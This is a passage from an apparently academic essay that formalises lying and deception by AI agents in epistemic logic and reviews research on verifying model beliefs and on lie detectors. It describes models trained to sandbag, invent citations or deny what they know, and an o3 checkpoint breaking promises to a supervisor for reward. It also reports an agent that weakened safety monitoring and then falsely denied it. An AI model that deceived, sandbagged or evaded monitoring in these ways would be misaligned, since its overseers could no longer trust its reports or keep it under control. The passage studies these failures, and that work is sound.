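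A list of active concepts would not do. If "tests", "fail" and "report" are all active, a might be judging that the tests failed, supposing it for the sake of argument, or planning to report a failure that never happened. Chalmers finds that the methods available in early 2025 each lack something that a thought log needs:

| Method | What researchers do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | disrupt the activity behind an answer, then restore parts of it to see which part brings the answer back | covers one fact at a time, chosen in advance |
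| Probing | train a classifier to read a proposition's truth value from the activity | needs examples with known truth values; does not obviously extend to goals |
| Sparse auto-encoders | re-encode the activity as a long list of features, few of them active at once | yields mostly concepts, not propositions |
| Chain of thought | read the reasoning that the model writes | the reasoning can be inaccurate and incomplete |

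In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens" for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It detects intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than earlier versions, but it still outputs only concepts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a system that describes a model's internal activity in full English sentences. One copy of the model turns a pattern of activity into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Because training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, the researchers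 checked these findings with independent methods.

Chalmers expected thought logging to take decades. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that translating internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. But the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. So if a's internal activity is translated as "the tests failed, but the report should say they passed", b could treat that as a lead but would need other evidence before accusing a of deception.

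The need for such tools is growing because models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

### Are a model's beliefs consistent?

KD45 assumes that no agent believes both φ and ¬φ. Whether that holds of a language model depends on how we count beliefs.

Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model recommended flying to Rome to see the tower, but when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with the Eiffel Tower. In another case, researchers trained a model to treat its user as female, but on new tasks it still assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

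If a single answer is enough for belief, the second model believes both that the user is female and that the user is not, and axiom D fails. If belief requires a stable pattern of answers, the model may have neither belief, and the axiom holds. Chalmers leans towards the second description. He suggests that a model whose verdict depends on the prompt makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief, or perhaps has beliefs relative to a context.

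The evidence therefore doesn't refute axiom D, but if we keep the axiom, the answer to many questions we would like to ask about a model will be "it believes neither".

### Does a model know what it believes?

The introspection axioms, 4 and 5, imply that a is always right about its own beliefs. Evidence against them is hard to get because b observes what a reports about itself, and the report may be insincere.

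Some findings do suggest that models have poor self-knowledge. Chalmers cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which models often gave false reasons for their answers in their written reasoning. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B introspects unreliably. Researchers often use this model as the basis for models with hidden behaviours.

The clearest problem is with reports about the past. Shkolnikov considers a game in which a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks which number it chose. Suppose we run the game many times, using random sampling only for the last answer. The model's state just before the last question is then identical in every run. If it answers "7" in one run and "3" in another, the difference arose while it was answering, so it cannot be reporting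 a different earlier choice in each run. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of reading such an answer as evidence of an earlier choice.

Luo and colleagues used a similar game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026). As Shkolnikov describes the study, they branched the conversation at different turns, asked the model each time what its secret was, and found that the answer drifted. They concluded that the model's belief about its secret was changing. Shkolnikov replies that each question adds text to the model's input, so the answer shows only what the model favours once the question is added, and there may never have been a belief to change.

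It makes little difference to b who is right, because a confession today is weak evidence of what a believed when it wrote r, whether a's beliefs drift or a makes up its answer when b asks. Shkolnikov thinks evidence from activations and interventions is needed to establish that a model has belief-like representations, but doesn't deny that models can have them.

### One believer across contexts

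Researchers studying lying often begin by asking a model a neutral question. If it answers correctly then but falsely under pressure, they label the second answer a lie. Smith and colleagues show that this label can be wrong because the second prompt may change what the model believes or lead it to play a role.

In one test by Smith and colleagues, the system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer. Gemini then said that it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim without strong contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about what it was, rather than causing it to lie.

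Another prompt, from a widely used honesty benchmark, cast the model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president that the documents were secure, and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When told it could stop role-playing on prompts from this benchmark, the model almost always returned to its real identity. When researchers asked what job the author of such a prompt probably had, the model often guessed AI safety researcher. Gemini seems to have been writing fiction with a character who lies, which is different from lying to the user.

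A third prompt claimed that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user build a biological weapon. The model Gemma often chose a wrong answer and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Gemma may well have believed that the answer was false, but it is unlikely to have wanted the user to believe it, since it added the explanation.

In all three cases, a model produced a false sentence after a prompt designed to elicit one, but it is not clear that any of the models lied. The belief is in doubt in the case of Gemini as Qwen, the intention in the case of Gemma, and both in the case of the secret agent.

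### Adding a place for the context

We can represent these shifts by giving belief a second index. Let B_a,g φ mean "a believes φ in context g". Suppose g is the context in which a wrote r, and h is a later one in which b shows a the same log and asks a neutral question. Then these two formulas can both be true:

B_a,h ¬σ

B_a,g σ

Axiom D now applies within one context at a time, so they don't conflict. But "a believes φ", with no context, has become ambiguous. It could mean that a believes φ in some context, or that it does so in every context:

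∃x B_a,x φ

∀x B_a,x φ

The first reading breaks two axioms of KD45. In the example, agent a would believe both σ and ¬σ, which axiom D rules out. Axiom K, closure under implication, also fails. Suppose agent a reads in one session that the exit code was 1, and in another that exit code 1 means a failed test. It believes each premise in one of the sessions, but it may not conclude in any session that the test failed.

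The second reading keeps axioms K and D, but very few beliefs will satisfy it. It also loses positive introspection, since a may believe φ in every context without believing, in any of them, that it believes φ in all the others. Keeping the index is better.

A lie told in context g then needs a belief and an intention in that same context:

C_ap,g σ ∧ B_a,g ¬σ ∧ I_a,g B_p σ

If b has shown only B_a,h ¬σ, the middle part does not follow. b needs a further premise:

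B_a,h ¬σ → B_a,g ¬σ

This premise is a claim about two particular contexts, and b has to argue for it. It is more plausible if a's input included the same log in both contexts and neither prompt invited a to play a role. Cooney and colleagues likewise require that a model know it is lying in the context where it lies. They note that some earlier researchers accepted a contrary belief held in any context, which is the reading with ∃.

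The index also weakens the earlier proof that a liar always believes it is lying. The proof still works within g, but if b later asks a whether it lied, the question creates a new context in which a's denial could be an honest mistake.

Deciding how finely to divide contexts is difficult. If a context is everything the model has read and written so far, b can never question a twice in the same context, because each question adds to it. Any conclusion about g from a later answer would then need a further premise like the one above. b can avoid this by reading a's internal activity, which b can record from g without adding to the context. If a context is a whole session, b can question a within it, but must assume that a's beliefs did not change during the session.

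### Verifying the belief first

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples in which a model says the opposite of what it believes. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that developers had trained to have hidden behaviours. For most families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

They therefore trained 13 models of their own from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. Some treat the user as female or as male and deny knowing the user's gender. Others do badly on purpose at mathematics questions in English, or invent academic citations when asked about AI safety. The training had four main steps:

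1. Write instructions that describe the hidden behaviour.
2. Collect the model's answers under those instructions to about 2,000 questions about the behaviour, mixed with ordinary trivia questions.
3. Have another model make small corrections.
4. Train the original model on the corrected answers without the instructions.

When a user asks one of the finished models whether it believes they are male or female, the model reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing this. It then replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

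To verify the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues removed any response whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. That reasoning might be only a trained habit, so they also looked for effects on tasks unlike those in training. For example, a model has to choose between the masculine *allé* and the feminine *allée* when it translates "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French.

| Models | What the researchers counted | Result |
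|---|---|---|
| Gender models, Qwen 3.5 | acts on the trained gender in new tasks | 60% |
| Gender models, Qwen 3.6 | acts on the trained gender in new tasks | 78% |
| Mathematics models | reasons about underperforming on new questions | 94% |

The best earlier model that Cooney and colleagues compared reached 49%. Even a firm belief may not produce 100%, because a model can often give an acceptable answer without using it. These results are good evidence that the belief does more than produce one stock reply, though they call their evidence probabilistic.

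They then tested several lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on the 13 trained ones. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly labelled honest, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
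| Probe that reads activity after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another model, judging the trained lies with access to the written reasoning, scored 0.82. But the researchers had selected for beliefs that show up in written reasoning, which favours such a judge. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is partly circular, because verifying that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a way of detecting the lie. Lies that no method can detect therefore never enter the test.

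A score of 0.82 would not settle b's accusation either. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports are lies, and that a detector flags 82% of the lies and clears 82% of the honest reports. It will flag 41 lies and 171 honest reports, so about four in five of the flagged reports will be honest.

### Training in beliefs about what others want

A deceiver also has beliefs about other agents' attitudes. Psychologists test for these with stories about false beliefs, such as one about a person who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review such tests on older models. GPT-3.5 could answer correctly on the original story but often made mistakes when the bag was transparent. Other researchers found that many of these errors disappeared once the story stated that a person can see into a transparent bag. A wrong answer about someone's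 belief may therefore result from a lack of knowledge about transparent bags.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs about others and observed what it did. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that an automatic grader scores highly, makes models do what they think will score well, even against the wishes of users or developers.

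Let φ be "the code uses list comprehensions", a compact way of building lists in Python, and write W_G and W_U for what the grader and the users want. The researchers trained two copies of a model to have opposite beliefs:

| Copy | Beliefs trained in |
|---|---|
| First | B_a W_G φ ∧ B_a W_U ¬φ |
| Second | B_a W_G ¬φ ∧ B_a W_U φ |

They did this by fine-tuning each copy on invented memos, articles and discussions, with about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. The documents describe what the parties want, not how AI models respond, so a change in behaviour is not simple imitation. If the first copy uses list comprehensions more often than the second, the model is favouring the grader's preference.

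Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model may not believe it or may treat it as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised such a prompt as a test and wrote the code the users preferred.

The contrast between two parties was necessary because it is difficult to change one nested belief without changing others. In early trials, the researchers changed beliefs about only one party, and the models drew conclusions about others. For example, they had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After training on documents about a fictional European law in favour of list comprehensions, the model inferred that the leadership must support the law and started using list comprehensions.

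Højmark and colleagues also tested a scenario in which the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but had to break the promise to complete its task. They used two stages from one training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

| Stage of training | Breaks promise if grader rewards completing the task | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

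The change of documents about doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late stage. This is strong evidence that a belief about the grader affected the late model's choice. The method had also identified the right party in a check on short Python tasks, using three models that the researchers had trained to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively.

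The early trials also support the context index. Models reliably stated the new belief when asked directly, but often showed no sign of it in coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to change the training recipe to make the belief more prominent, and recall stayed low in some settings. An auditor who relied on direct questions would have credited those models with a belief they did not act on.

The results are rates over hundreds of runs. b could cite them as evidence that models like a tend to write what a grader rewards, but they don't establish what a believed when it sent r.

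### Ruling out simpler explanations

Deferred commitment is one of the four mistakes in inferring a deceptive mechanism from a deceptive-looking output that Shkolnikov warns against. The other three also matter to b.

A language model gives each possible next word or word fragment a score, and a random draw then often decides which one appears. When the tests have failed, model a can score "tests fail" much higher than "tests pass" and still output the false report "tests pass" because of the draw. Agent b should therefore check the scores as well as the words, or repeat the run many times.

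A model may also favour a false answer for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone. Shkolnikov's test compares how often a model denies an insider trade it made, which protects its gains, with how often it confesses to a trade it never made, which has no such advantage. A model that does both equally often is just unreliable. Agent b can make the same comparison by giving agent a some passing logs. If agent a reports passing logs as failures about as often as it reports failing logs as passes, agent b has little reason to suspect that it intends to deceive.

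The last mistake is to assume that a deceptive strategy arose within the model, when it may have come from the prompt or from training examples. The strategy's origin affects who is to blame, but not whether I_a B_p σ is true, because an agent that follows a misleading script in order to fool p still intends to fool p.

Shkolnikov experimented on two families of open models and found behaviour that looked deceptive but did not involve the proposed mechanism. Other interventions showed that a model's preference for a deceptive answer can depend on what the recipient already knows. This is the kind of evidence b needs to establish the intention that a lie requires.

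### Why correct feedback does not guarantee honesty

p might hope to avoid all this by training a to report its beliefs. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on that approach. They use causal diagrams like those in the last section, with one for the actual environment and another for the agent's own view of it. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable.

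An agent a can be honest in this sense without believing its answer in the sense of B_a. If a assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to three possible causes of a failure, the honest answer is the first cause, even though, by a's own probabilities, that answer is probably wrong.

In one of their examples, an agent labels code as correct or incorrect and a human engineer checks the labels. Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes during training but later misses some subtle bugs that the agent can see.

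| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Agent that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, no bug | correct | correct | correct |
| In training, obvious bug | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Later, subtle bug | correct | incorrect | correct |

Both agents get full marks in training, so feedback on their answers gives no reason to prefer the honest one. The general theorem has three conditions:

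- The reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation.
- The training procedure is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training.

Under these conditions, the procedure may produce an agent that gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every agent that performs optimally will copy the evaluator.

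The first theorem shows only that training may go wrong, not how likely this is. It also doesn't cover procedures that examine agents' internals and favour honest agents. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a source of better feedback.

The proofs also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question is about the value of one of those variables, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The last assumption excludes an agent that misreads the log, so a real agent could fail to report the truth in more ways than the theorems cover.

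A more encouraging theorem partly explains why developers reward correct answers anyway. In suitable environments, a capable enough agent that is in a position to work out the answer is honest exactly when it is truthful. But b still can't infer much from a's good record. If reviewers found every earlier report accurate, a may have been reporting its beliefs or predicting what the reviewers would accept.

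### A false denial in October 2026

In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. According to OpenAI, the agent had taken routine instructions as permission. The company said it had no satisfying explanation.

Let d be the agent and let ω (omega) be "d weakened the monitoring". Let q be whoever received d's denial of ω, and let h be the context in which d made that denial.

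| Claim | Formula | Does the reported evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| d made a false statement. | C_dq,h ¬ω ∧ ω | yes |
| d lied. | C_dq,h ¬ω ∧ B_d,h ω ∧ I_d,h B_q ¬ω | not established |
| d deceived q by lying. | (LIE_dq,h(¬ω) ⇒ B_q ¬ω) ∧ ω | not established |

How strongly d's having performed the action suggests that its denial was a lie depends on what was still in its input when it wrote the denial. If the record of the action had dropped out, d may have produced the denial because it seemed likely, much as a model in the guessing game produces a number.

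d may also have thought of the action under another description, as in test 4. An agent that takes an instruction as permission might believe that it carried out a routine change, and not believe that it weakened the monitoring, even if these were the same act. Then B_d,h ω is false and the denial was sincere.

Investigators with access to the agent could test these explanations by checking whether the record was in its input, and by rerunning the agent from that point with a question about the specific change instead of "monitoring". They could also apply the behavioural test for intention from the last section, by telling the agent that q has already read the logs and seeing whether it still denies the action.

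For deception they would also need evidence that q believed the denial.
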